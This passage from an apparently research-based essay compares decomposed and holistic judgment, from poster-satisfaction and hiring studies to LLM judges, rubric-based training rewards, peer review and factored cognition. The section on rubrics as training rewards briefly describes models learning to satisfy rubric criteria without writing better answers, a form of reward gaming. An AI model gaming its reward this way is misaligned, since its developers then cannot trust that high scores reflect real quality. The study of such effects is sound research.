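Agreement with experts is also a questionable standard for a preference, because someone who enjoys a jam that experts dislike hasn't obviously made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore asked whether people stayed happy with their own choices.

Their participants were 43 female students at the University of Virginia. Each saw five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them rated the posters and then, to their surprise, got to choose one to take home while nobody was watching. An average of 25 days later, a caller asked whether they still had the poster, had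 hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. The satisfaction scores in the table are in standard deviations above or below the average.

| | Gave reasons | Gave no reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an art poster | 14 of 22 (64%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Later satisfaction | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Satisfaction of those who chose an art poster | −0.10 | 0.23 |
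| Satisfaction of those who chose a humorous poster | −0.45 | −0.17 (one person) |

Wilson and colleagues suggest that the students found it hard to say what they liked about the Monet but easy to say something nice about the cat poster. The students who gave reasons listed about twice as many points in favor of the humorous posters as against them, and their ratings closely followed the reasons they had written. As they forgot those reasons, they may have returned to their usual taste and stopped wanting the poster they had chosen.

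The table supports only part of this explanation. The least satisfied students were those who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster, but the caller reached only six of them. Students who had given reasons and still chose an art poster also seemed less satisfied than those who had given none. A switch to the wrong kind of poster can't explain that difference. The groups are too small to establish whether the explanation is right.

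Art education may have protected some students from the effect of giving reasons. Among those who had taken few art courses, later satisfaction was −0.54 for students who gave reasons and 0.21 for those who did not, compared with −0.02 and 0.14 among those who had taken more. The difference between these two gaps could be due to chance, but one would expect it if training gives people better words for what they see.

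### From one person's reasons to a tree

In all these experiments, each participant saw or tasted everything, thought about her reasons and gave her own overall verdict. Nobody had different people judge a poster's colour, subject and composition and then combined their scores. The students who rated every attribute of every course came closest to this, but they still made the final choice themselves. A fixed rule might have used their ratings better than they did. If rating the attributes only makes courses look more alike, without changing their order, a rule that picks the highest total still finds the right one, although small errors in the ratings matter more.

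The difficulty of putting feelings into words could be a bigger problem in a tree. A student who struggles to explain why she likes the Monet still has that feeling, and it can influence her choice. But if someone in a tree leaves such a feeling out of her report, the person above her never learns of it, just as Ought's judges could miss praise that no single sentence of a film review expressed. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attending to a feeling without explaining it did not disrupt people's attitudes the way analysing reasons did. A tree may therefore do better if people are asked how strongly a picture appeals to them rather than why.

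The experiments also provide little evidence about a judge who reflects for years, because the students thought about their reasons only briefly. Wilson and colleagues accept that a longer analysis might not have done the same harm. In another of their studies, though, analysing reasons four separate times changed people's attitudes about as much as doing it once.

### When analysis improves a preference

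Analysis can also correct a preference. Suppose someone enjoys a wine partly because she has seen its high price. If she lists her reasons and realizes that the price influenced her, she may rate the wine lower, which seems an improvement. The student who reasons herself out of preferring the Monet changes her mind in much the same way, so the change alone doesn't show whether analysis has helped.

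One way to test whether listing reasons removes a suspected influence is to compare ratings made with and without that influence. Suppose people give a wine 8 out of 10 when they know the price and 5 when they don't. If listing reasons lowers the first rating to 6 and leaves the second at 5, it has probably removed some of the influence of the price. If it also lowers the second rating to 3, it has changed something else, perhaps by drawing attention to whatever faults are easiest to name. Researchers could then teach some of the tasters a better vocabulary for wine. If their rating no longer falls when they give reasons, the earlier drop was probably due to difficulty finding the words.

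Later satisfaction is also useful evidence, especially for a poster someone sees every day. A similar experiment could test a tree by using it to choose posters for some participants, while others chose for themselves with or without giving reasons, and asking all of them a month later how satisfied they were. But a return to an earlier preference shows only that the preference persists. Wilson and colleagues mention racial prejudice as a reaction that would be worth changing, even temporarily, by examining the reasons for it. If a prize juror examined her prejudice, voted for a novelist she would otherwise have dismissed, and regretted the vote three weeks later when the prejudice returned, her regret would not be evidence that she had voted for the wrong book.

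## Measured comparisons of scoring by parts and judging the whole

When the outcome of a decision becomes known, researchers can check a verdict assembled from parts and a verdict on the whole against the same facts. They can do this in hiring, because an employer eventually learns whether a new employee is good at the job, but a prize jury may never find out whether it chose the right book.

### Formulas and experts

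Psychologists have argued about such comparisons since Paul Meehl's 1954 book on the subject. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the two methods, which start from the same data about a person, such as test results, life history and an interviewer's ratings. With the *clinical* method, an expert thinks the data over, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and reaches a verdict. With the *mechanical* method, someone enters the data into a fixed formula.

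The Apgar score for newborn babies is a simple example of the mechanical method. A midwife rates the baby's heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour from 0 to 2 each and adds up the five numbers. She still judges each sign herself, and the formula only replaces the step of merging her five impressions into one. Results in favour of formulas therefore support combining judgments by rule, but they don't show that the expert who supplies those judgments is unnecessary.

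Formulas usually do at least as well as experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of health and behaviour and found mechanical predictions about 10% more accurate than experts' on average. Mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) found that hiring and admissions predictions were consistently less accurate when people combined the data in their heads rather than with a formula. According to the abstract reprinted by Decision Science News, this held even for experts who knew the jobs and organizations, and formulas improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%. The improvement would seem smaller to an employer choosing between applicants.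 For example, the experts' verdicts might have a correlation of 0.30 with later performance, and the formula's 0.45. If scores and performance follow bell curves, the experts would then rank the better of two random applicants higher about 60% of the time, and the formula about 65%.

One reason for the gap is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same data, while a judge's verdicts vary, as *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement* points out. A formula can therefore beat an expert even if it only reproduces her usual opinion. Suppose random variation accounts for 36% of the variance in her verdicts. Their correlation with the outcome is then √0.64, or 0.8, times that of a formula that captures the consistent part. If the formula's correlation is 0.45, hers is 0.36. She would reach about 0.42 if she judged each applicant on four separate occasions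 and averaged the results. A reflective judge with plenty of time could make up much of this loss, but an expert with only one afternoon could not.

Somebody also has to choose the formula's weights. An employer can fit them to the records of past employees, but no such records exist for a tree applied to a new kind of question. Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that this lack often matters less than expected, because a formula that weights every factor equally can still predict well. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, note that practitioners still seldom use formulas.

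Experts have an advantage when the formula omits something important. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the expert knows that he has just broken his leg. The outcomes used in the hiring and admissions studies also aren't entirely neutral between the two methods. Some are supervisors' ratings, which may be overall impressions themselves, and others are grade averages, which a university calculates from separate marks.

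### Lawyers and their rubrics

Legal work, like novels and research papers, has no outcome that settles how good it is. A brief can win or lose because of the facts or the law, regardless of its quality. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore created drafts whose order of quality they had decided in advance, and tested which judging method recovered that order.

They took 30 tasks that the legal AI company Harvey had built to resemble work at large law firms, such as outlining a reply brief or revising an indemnification clause. For each task, they told Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate drafts. The instructions raised or lowered six qualities together, including analytical depth, completeness and willingness to take a position. The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For any one task, a lawyer either scored three drafts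 with a rubric legal experts had written for that task, or compared the drafts in pairs.

| | Comparing two drafts | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs placed in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the drafts came out in exactly the intended order, and 0 means their order had no relation to the intended one. Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgments on a task before ranking the three levels, so the figure of 0.908 doesn't mean that individual lawyers were nearly always right. Each pair of levels received about 17 votes per task. If each vote is right 66.9% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. Pooling rubric scores helps only if the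 scores favor the better draft on average, just as voting on puzzle moves helped only when most votes were right.

When Yang and colleagues used the rubrics to compare two drafts criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The rest more often favoured the better draft. The experts had written the rubrics before anyone chose the six qualities, so a rubric might have given credit for mentioning a clause that all three drafts of a memo mentioned, but not for analysing it deeply. Rubrics written with those qualities in mind might have distinguished the drafts much better.

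Length may explain much of the lawyers' success with comparisons. The draft meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. The lawyers didn't always choose the longer draft, or they would have been right nearly every time. But when 12 of them judged 300 pairs again, after Claude had rewritten the worse draft to be longer than the excellent one, they preferred the excellent draft only 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

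Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length, L, and of everything else, Q, from two equations:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L
0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L.

These give L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about 66% of the original advantage over chance came from length. With drafts of equal length, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, although the rubric scores came from drafts of the original lengths, and reversing the lengths might have lowered them too. The calculation assumes that the rewriting changed only length. But a longer draft may contain more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers had good reason to change their minds.

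The experiment also changed two things at once, as the table below shows.

| | One draft at a time | Two drafts side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the whole | Give each draft an overall grade | Say which draft is better (tested) |
| Judging the parts | Score each draft on every criterion (tested) | Say which draft is better on each criterion |

The lawyers may have done better with comparisons because people generally find it easier to compare two things than to score one, and not because the lawyers were judging the whole. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers' tacit judgment may also play a part. If it were the main cause, we would expect the most senior lawyers to gain most from comparing whole drafts, but their advantage in pairwise accuracy was the smallest of any group.

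### Which text to divide

Other studies keep the type of judgment fixed and change only whether the judge divides the question. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave language models a question, a reference answer and a second answer, and asked whether the reference supported the second answer fully, partly or not at all. A correct answer that left something out counted as partly supported.

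Zhang compared four ways of instructing a model to grade answers: grade the answer as a whole, split the answer into claims and check each against the reference, split the reference into claims and check that the answer covers each, or do both kinds of splitting. The table gives the percentage of correct grades on two sets of 400 answers.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
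| **Incomplete answers (ASQA)** | | | |
| Whole answer | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Split the answer | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Split the reference | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 |
| Split both | 90.0 | 80.3 | 75.5 |
| **Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA)** | | | |
| Whole answer | 97.0 | 96.8 | 93.0 |
| Split the answer | 97.5 | 97.8 | 96.3 |
| Split the reference | 98.5 | 97.3 | 95.5 |
| Split both | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.8 |

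On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts, grading the whole answer beat splitting it into claims by 7.25 to 15.5 points across four models, including one that isn't in the table. One question is about the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. The reference says when Congress passed it and when the states ratified it, while the incomplete answer gives only the ratification date, December 6, 1865. A model that splits the answer finds one claim, confirms it, and may declare the answer fully supported. If the model splits the reference instead, its list of claims includes the missing date. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, splitting the answer did slightly better than grading the whole, but for two of the four models the difference was too small to be reliable.

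The large gain from splitting the reference comes partly from how the test was made. Zhang made the incomplete answers by keeping the first half of a list of correct answers, and checking the list item by item is bound to reveal the missing half. The ranking of the methods also depends on what "supported" means. Zhang regraded 60 answers by hand and accepted nine of the incomplete ones, including the one about the amendment, because what they did say was correct. By that standard, splitting the answer narrowly beat grading the whole with all three models, and splitting the reference came last.

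Checking a tree for omissions requires somebody to supply a complete reference. The students who saw the shortened diagram of why cars won't start would have noticed the gaps at once if they could have compared it with the full one. The reflective judge usually has no complete version to compare against, so an omission is as hard for her to find by splitting as it is for the nodes.

### Essays scored by separate graders

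In Zhang's study, a single model saw everything and chose the final grade freely, whichever text it had divided into parts. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) came closer to factored evaluation by sending each criterion to the model in a separate call. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 to score school essays and to judge how well other models had followed instructions, then compared the results with human scores.

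The models' ratings of instruction-following agreed better with people's when the models gave one overall score than when they answered a list of yes-or-no questions. The way the models received the questions made a much larger difference. The figures below are rank correlations with human scores.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Criteria in separate calls | 0.464 | 0.445 |
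| All criteria in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |

When a model answered all the questions together, it said "yes" to nearly everything. Huynh and colleagues suspect that early answers influenced later ones. Such influence would reduce one of the main benefits of adding up scores. Averaging five scores cuts the error variance to one-fifth of a single score's if the errors are independent, but only to three-fifths if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5.

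The essay results were mixed. On one essay question, GPT-4o's scores agreed with human scores better on most separate criteria than on the overall score. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the overall rubric, but Llama did better with the overall score on the same question, so complexity can't be the whole explanation. These figures compare model and human scores one criterion at a time, so they don't show whether the criterion scores combined would match the overall human score.

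In a more direct check using human scores, the rank correlation between overall scores and combined scores on separate criteria was 0.591, 0.656 and 0.681 on three essay questions. If there were no ties, 0.6 would mean that the two methods ordered 80% of pairs the same way. Some of the disagreement is unsurprising, because different people gave the two kinds of score and the criteria didn't match. One list of criteria included spelling and punctuation, which the overall scorers were told to ignore. Huynh and colleagues also combined the scores strictly, ranking one essay above another only if it was at least as good on every criterion.

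### Five dimensions of a voice

Parts and whole agree most closely in a study of recorded speech. In *SPEECHCRITIC*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had people listen to a line in English and two Japanese versions of it, then choose the better version. The listeners next compared the versions on five dimensions: the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults. They could declare a tie on a dimension but not overall. Because listeners compared the same two versions both overall and on each dimension, the study avoids the confusion in the experiment with lawyers.

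Three people judged most pairs. Huo and colleagues added up the votes on the five dimensions with equal weights:

s = Σ (votes for A − votes for B) / 3.

Suppose two listeners prefer A's timing and one calls it a tie, which adds 2/3, while one prefers A's emotion and two prefer B's, which subtracts 1/3. With ties on everything else, the sum s is 1/3, and the formula picks A. On 302 pairs, this sum predicted the majority's overall choice 93.0% of the time. A model that could give each dimension its own weight was right 92.1% of the time, which fits Dawes's argument for equal weights.

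The sum correctly predicted the overall choice in 82.6% of the 293 Spanish pairs. The Spanish choices were harder to predict partly because the listeners disagreed more. All three chose the same version in 48% of the Spanish pairs, compared with about 60% of the Japanese ones.

The results probably overstate how well scores on the parts predict the overall verdict, because the same people gave both and gave the overall verdict first. Someone who has just chosen A may rate A's timing more generously, or look for dimensions that justify her choice, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. A tree would have no overall verdict to influence its nodes. Researchers could test how much this matters by having different listeners score each dimension, without making an overall choice, and checking whether the summed scores still predict what a separate group prefers. Even then, the listener judging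 emotion would have to hear the whole recording.

### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers also use rubrics to train language models. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it on each criterion, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can instead reward the model with a single score for the whole answer, often from a second model trained to predict people's preferences.

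Several groups have reported gains from rubrics. Yang and colleagues cite work in which rubric rewards taught models to follow instructions better than rewards learned from preferences did, and outperformed a single overall grade in medicine and science. In their survey of rubrics for language models, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) conclude that checklists consistently outperform single-number rewards. They also describe work showing that a fixed rubric does not easily capture a complicated standard of quality.

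A model may also learn to satisfy the criteria without writing better answers. If a legal rubric gives a point for mentioning a risk, one vague sentence about it may earn as much as a careful paragraph. In the experiment with lawyers, drafts of different quality often earned the same points, which suggests how easily this could happen. But that experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show how far a model would exploit such a rubric.

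Huo and colleagues observed a change of this kind when they trained a model to judge speech. They rewarded it for correct verdicts on the five dimensions, but only where one version was better, so it got no reward for recognizing a tie. Its overall accuracy rose slightly, from 69.5% to 71.2%, but its score on the dimensions, which counts ties as much as wins for either version, fell from 52.4 to 45.7. That score fell because the reward left out ties, which people chose more than half the time. Rewarding only the overall verdict changed neither figure much.

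Rewards based on whole answers have weaknesses too. A model trained on the lawyers' preferences might learn mainly to write longer memos. Huo and colleagues also found that listeners often preferred one model's longer explanations, chiefly when that model had misjudged at least one dimension or both models had picked the wrong winner. With a rubric, a developer can at least see which criterion a model is exploiting and rewrite it, whereas a single preference comes without a reason.

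### When the parts recover the whole

Adding up scores works well when strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. In speech, lively emotion may compensate for slightly awkward timing. But a legal memo might meet 19 of 20 criteria and still be worthless because it relies on a law no longer in force. The person writing the rubric can make that criterion a veto, as Ought did with every step of an argument, but she has to know which failures make the whole answer worthless.

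The criteria also have to cover the differences among the things being judged. Suppose a draft's quality is the sum of a part the rubric measures and an unrelated part it doesn't. Among all lawyers' drafts, the measured part might have four times the variance of the unmeasured part. Perfectly accurate rubric scores would then correlate with quality at √(4/5), or 0.89. Now suppose that only the best drafts remain and nearly all of them meet the criteria, so that the measured part has half the variance of the unmeasured part. The correlation falls to √(1/3), or 0.58, although neither the rubric nor the accuracy of the scoring has changed.

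A rubric that screens out poor applicants well may therefore be a bad way to choose between two finalists. It may also stop working as language models improve, since training a model to meet the criteria removes the differences the rubric can detect. Someone can then compare the best drafts as wholes, look for what makes one better, and add that to the rubric. The new rubric will work until most drafts meet that criterion too.

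## Research taste

*Research taste* is the ability to tell which problems, approaches and results are worth pursuing before the evidence is in. A developer who revises a rubric soon finds out whether it works, because more drafts arrive the next day, but researchers wait much longer to learn whether they chose the right work. AI agents now write code and run experiments at the leading AI companies, but a risk assessment of four of these companies found no evidence that any relied on agents to set its research agenda, as Kanke notes in *rTaste* (2026).

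Research taste is a useful test of the tree because it resembles both hiring and art. People eventually find out whether they chose a good project, as they do with a new employee, but this can take years, and usually nobody learns how the rejected projects would have turned out. Experts also often can't say why one idea appeals to them more than another, as with paintings.

Even a good record is hard to establish. A researcher who picks the better of two projects 65% of the time would need about 85 such choices, with both outcomes known each time, to have an 80% chance of showing that she does better than a coin toss at the usual level of statistical significance. At two choices a year, that would take more than forty years.

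### The argument from insight

On a podcast about AI alignment, Rohin Shah described a common argument against factored cognition, which is that mathematical geniuses such as Srinivasa Ramanujan could answer very hard problems immediately. When asked how he did it, Ramanujan said he saw that the answer should be a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on), then asked himself which one. Shah said this did not sound very decomposable, and that such flashes of insight would be the hard cases.

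Evan Hubinger argued in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that a model that imitates HCH won't be able to do the work people want from advanced AI if the most valuable tasks require flashes of insight that trees of people can't replicate. But it should be able to do that work if people can always break a task they can't solve into easier ones. Hubinger added that this only has to be true of the trained people the model imitates.

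Rafael Harth quotes Shah's example in *Intuition*, part of a series of posts on factored cognition, and replies that intuition is not a separate kind of thinking. People call a result intuitive when they can't explain it afterwards. For example, a mathematician may feel at once that a conjecture is true and find a short proof two minutes later. The proof can't be the reason she first believed it, but once she has it, she no longer says she knows it by intuition. Catching a ball takes a lot of calculation that the catcher never notices, but nobody calls it a flash of genius.

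Harth doesn't think this rescues the tree. If nearly all the steps in anyone's thinking are hidden, every node depends on steps that the tree can't divide. He calls these *cognitive primitives*, a term he got from another alignment researcher. A professional chess player uses one to judge how promising a position is, and Ramanujan used one to come up with answers to certain problems. People usually develop them through talent and years of experience. A tree can start with experts, but its nodes work too briefly to develop many new primitives, whereas one person thinking for a long time could.

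The tree can do without Ramanujan's primitive if the answer is short enough to find by searching, but searching soon becomes hopeless as the answer gets longer. Suppose the answer is a continued fraction with ten terms, each a whole number from one to ten. There are 10 billion of these, so in the tree of 1.1 billion people, each person on the lowest level could calculate the value of ten of them in a day and see whether any matched. With twenty terms, each person would have to try 100 billion.

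Searching also requires a quick way to recognize the right answer. Ramanujan's guesses needed checking too, since some of his claims about prime numbers were false. Nobody can quickly check whether a research direction will be worth five years of work, so a tree could list a million directions, but choosing among them would still require taste.

Finding an idea is a different task from endorsing it, and Hubinger worries mainly about finding. A tree that never thinks of a continued fraction is less capable than Ramanujan, but it might still agree with him about every formula he showed it. Giving the tree and the reflective judge the same list of proposals would test whether they reach the same verdicts. In that test, the argument from insight matters only if the judge also needs a flash of insight to see that a proposal is good. Harth's mathematician suggests that this can happen, because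 she believed the conjecture before she had any argument for it. She found a proof in two minutes, but a researcher who feels the same way about a project may wait years for any results.

### How reviewers combine their scores

Peer reviewers endorse or reject other people's ideas, and conferences often ask them to judge both specific qualities of a paper and the paper as a whole. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Nihar Shah and Procaccia, 2018) analyzes 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers submitted to IJCAI 2017, an AI conference. Each reviewer scored a paper from 1 to 10 on originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality, and gave an overall recommendation on the same scale.

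Reviewers weigh these criteria differently. A few who care most about experiments may reject a very original paper that the rest of the field would have welcomed. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore looked for a single rule f that turns a review's criterion scores x into a recommendation. They required only that higher scores never lead to a lower recommendation, and chose the rule that minimized

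Σ |y − f(x)|,

where y is the recommendation the reviewer actually gave and the sum covers all the reviews.

"Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review" proves that, within a broad family of ways to measure the error, only the sum of absolute errors meets three conditions. The resulting rule must agree with the reviewers when they are unanimous, it must never rank a paper below one with worse recommendations, and no reviewer may gain by exaggerating. For example, suppose two reviewers think a paper deserves 1 and 0. Minimizing squared errors gives it 0.5, but the first reviewer can raise that to 1 by claiming the paper deserves 2. Minimizing absolute errors gives a median, which her exaggeration doesn't change. The proof assumes that the reviewers agree on every criterion score and differ only in how they combine the scores, which is seldom true of real reviews.

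The rule's recommendation differed from the reviewer's by an average of 0.47 points. Technical quality and significance had the most influence, and each extra point had about the same effect. Writing and relevance mattered only when they were very good or very bad. A weighted sum would therefore have misrepresented how these reviewers judged. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) uses the same kind of gap to measure how subjective evaluators are. But a small gap can also mean that reviewers decide first and then adjust their criterion scores to fit.

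When Noothigattu and colleagues used the rule to pick as many papers as the conference had accepted, 79.2% of its choices matched the conference's. About 135 of the 649 places would have gone to different papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS, another AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. About half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Replacing the reviewers seems to change more decisions than replacing their overall impressions with a rule, though the rule had the advantage of using the original reviewers' scores.

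None of this shows which papers deserved the 135 places. Noothigattu and colleagues think the rule's selection is better because it represents the whole community's opinion, but a community can undervalue originality. The papers' later influence would be some evidence, and enough time has passed to examine it.

The organizers of an earlier conference, AAAI 2013, tried to write the rule by hand because they wanted reviewers to prefer exciting but imperfect papers to safe ones. They told reviewers to score eight criteria from 1 to 6 and to strongly accept any paper with a 5 or 6 on at least one criterion and no 1s. But a dull paper could qualify just by being clearly written. Many reviewers ignored the instructions, presumably because they could recognize exciting papers better without the rule.

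### More agreement is not better taste

The US National Institutes of Health once refused to have reviewers score grant proposals by separate criteria, on the grounds that nobody had tested the method on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) reports two such tests. Some people at a scientific convention gave each talk one overall rating, while others rated it on five criteria.

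The people who used separate criteria agreed with each other more in four of the six sessions. The difference was statistically significant in three of those four, and across all six sessions combined. In a second study, on posters, separate criteria again produced more agreement, but the difference could have been due to chance. Ratings on separate criteria also varied less in 35 of the 43 sessions across both studies.

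Agreement matters when a funding decision shouldn't depend on who happens to read the proposal, but raters can agree and still be wrong. If everyone rated talks by the number of slides, they would agree perfectly without learning anything about the research. Using separate criteria could also increase agreement by leaving out something that only a few experienced listeners notice. Arkes and colleagues measured whether raters agreed with each other, not whether their ratings predicted how the work turned out. Every rater also saw the whole presentation, so the studies didn't test what happens when different people judge different parts.

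### Two questions and six days

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents have the judgment to carry out a whole project. They obtained the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would for the conference.

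One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data already given to a model for numerical tables. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human engineering help. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

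Both original authors objected mainly to the evidence the agents chose and the conclusions they drew from it. The agents tested promising ideas on small sets of hand-picked or artificial examples and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other, working on a detector, tried six approaches and dismissed them all within fourteen hours. It then spent most of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which Viet Nguyen, one of the two authors, called "a huge leap". Both also found the writing very hard to follow.

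The agents' own reviews are especially relevant to decomposed verdicts because a correct list of faults was of little use without a sense of which one ruined the paper. Separate AI reviewers found many of the faults in the drafts that the authors later considered most serious, including the hand-picked examples. But they listed these among many minor complaints, and the agents gave all the complaints similar weight, adding caveats and further checks when they should have started again with better data. It is also unclear how good the AI reviewers were. They never recommended acceptance in the agents' own review process, but they had no good paper to review, so they might have rejected a good one too.

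Two cases can't show how often agents would fail. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors gave a median estimate of a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate were right, both papers would fail 49% of the time. Even agents that succeeded three times in four would fail twice in a row one time in sixteen. The details of the failures are more informative than the count, since neither paper came close to acceptance and both failed in similar ways. A second attempt at the detector question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had many of the same problems.

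The authors knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI self-improvement will soon run out of control. The agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. The study doesn't show whether dividing the work helped or harmed the agents' judgment, because nobody gave the same questions to a differently organized group of agents or to a person with the same six days.

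### What counts as a good idea

Researchers who train or test models on judging ideas need a standard for what makes an idea good. They could ask experts, but experts' opinions can change once somebody tries the idea. Kanke describes a study in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas, but the models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas.

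In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to read the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and pick the one with more citations. Training raised the accuracy of one version of Qwen3, an open model, from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without this training. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training examples.

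Citations partly reflect how fashionable a topic is and how many people work on it. An abstract also usually reports findings, so a model that reads it is judging finished work, whereas someone with research taste has to choose a project before there are any findings.

Other studies use experimental results as the standard. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can predict which of two ideas will score higher on a set of tests. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding related papers, was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, compared with 50% for guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains smaller models similarly on 11,488 pairs of ideas. Experimental results are more objective than citations, but an idea can score higher without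 leading to further progress, and researchers can learn a great deal from a failed experiment. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) therefore has models choose the next direction for a particular project instead of predicting a result.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with what researchers in the same area went on to publish. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding the directions researchers would pursue than at turning them into the specific approaches researchers would take. But this standard can penalize a model for proposing a good idea that everyone else overlooked, which is arguably the best sign of taste.

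### Running the rejected experiments too

Kanke had six AI models each read seven recent papers on language processing and propose five small follow-up experiments per paper. The models predicted whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Other AI models then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, which avoided one of the main difficulties in judging taste. Three AI auditors judged the results.

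Each model did this once as a single researcher with continuous memory and once as a team of separate copies. In the team, two copies proposed experiments, a third criticized them, and a fourth chose the final five. The table shows the average number of those five that were sound, valuable and new.

| | Single researcher | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.57 | 3.29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
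| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.33 | 3.14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.00 | 3.71 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.71 | 2.00 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| All six models | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| Cost of five proposals | $15.30 | $23.90 |

The two smaller models, Luna and Muse Spark, appear to have gained most from working as a team. But with only seven papers, the overall improvement could be due to chance, and the teams also cost more. The single researchers and the teams proposed different experiments, so these figures measure how well they found ideas.

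The rankings come closer to testing endorsement. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than taking whichever experiment the model had written first. They were also not shown to be better than the choices of a fresh copy that had read only the original paper and short descriptions of the five experiments. The fresh copy's predictions were about as accurate as the original model's, although a model working alone had also searched the literature and been able to read the code before predicting. In a team, the copy that made the predictions could do neither.

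A local judge may lose more by seeing only a summary than this result suggests. If neither copy had much taste, the one given the extra context may have been unable to use it. An experienced researcher might have noticed something in the code that changed her mind. Kanke has published all 415 proposals with their results, so others could test this by asking experienced researchers to rank the same sets of five before seeing the results. Some could judge each proposal as a whole, and others could each score a single criterion. Human experts would still need to check the auditors, since two of the three were models that had also proposed experiments.

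## Which verdict has authority when they disagree

If two methods of ranking proposed experiments pick different winners, the experiments' results will help show which method's choice was better. Rankings of Parfit's populations can't be tested this way, and people who disagree about which verdict to believe may have an underlying disagreement about what would make either verdict right.

### Defining the right answer or tracking it

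One view is that the right answer is by definition whatever the reflective judge would endorse. A tree that reaches a different verdict is then wrong, however good its reasoning looks. On another view, the right answer doesn't depend on what anyone concludes, so both verdicts are evidence about it and either can be wrong. Someone could also define the right answer as whatever HCH returns. A judge who disagrees with HCH is then one person thinking alone, and her verdict has no special authority.

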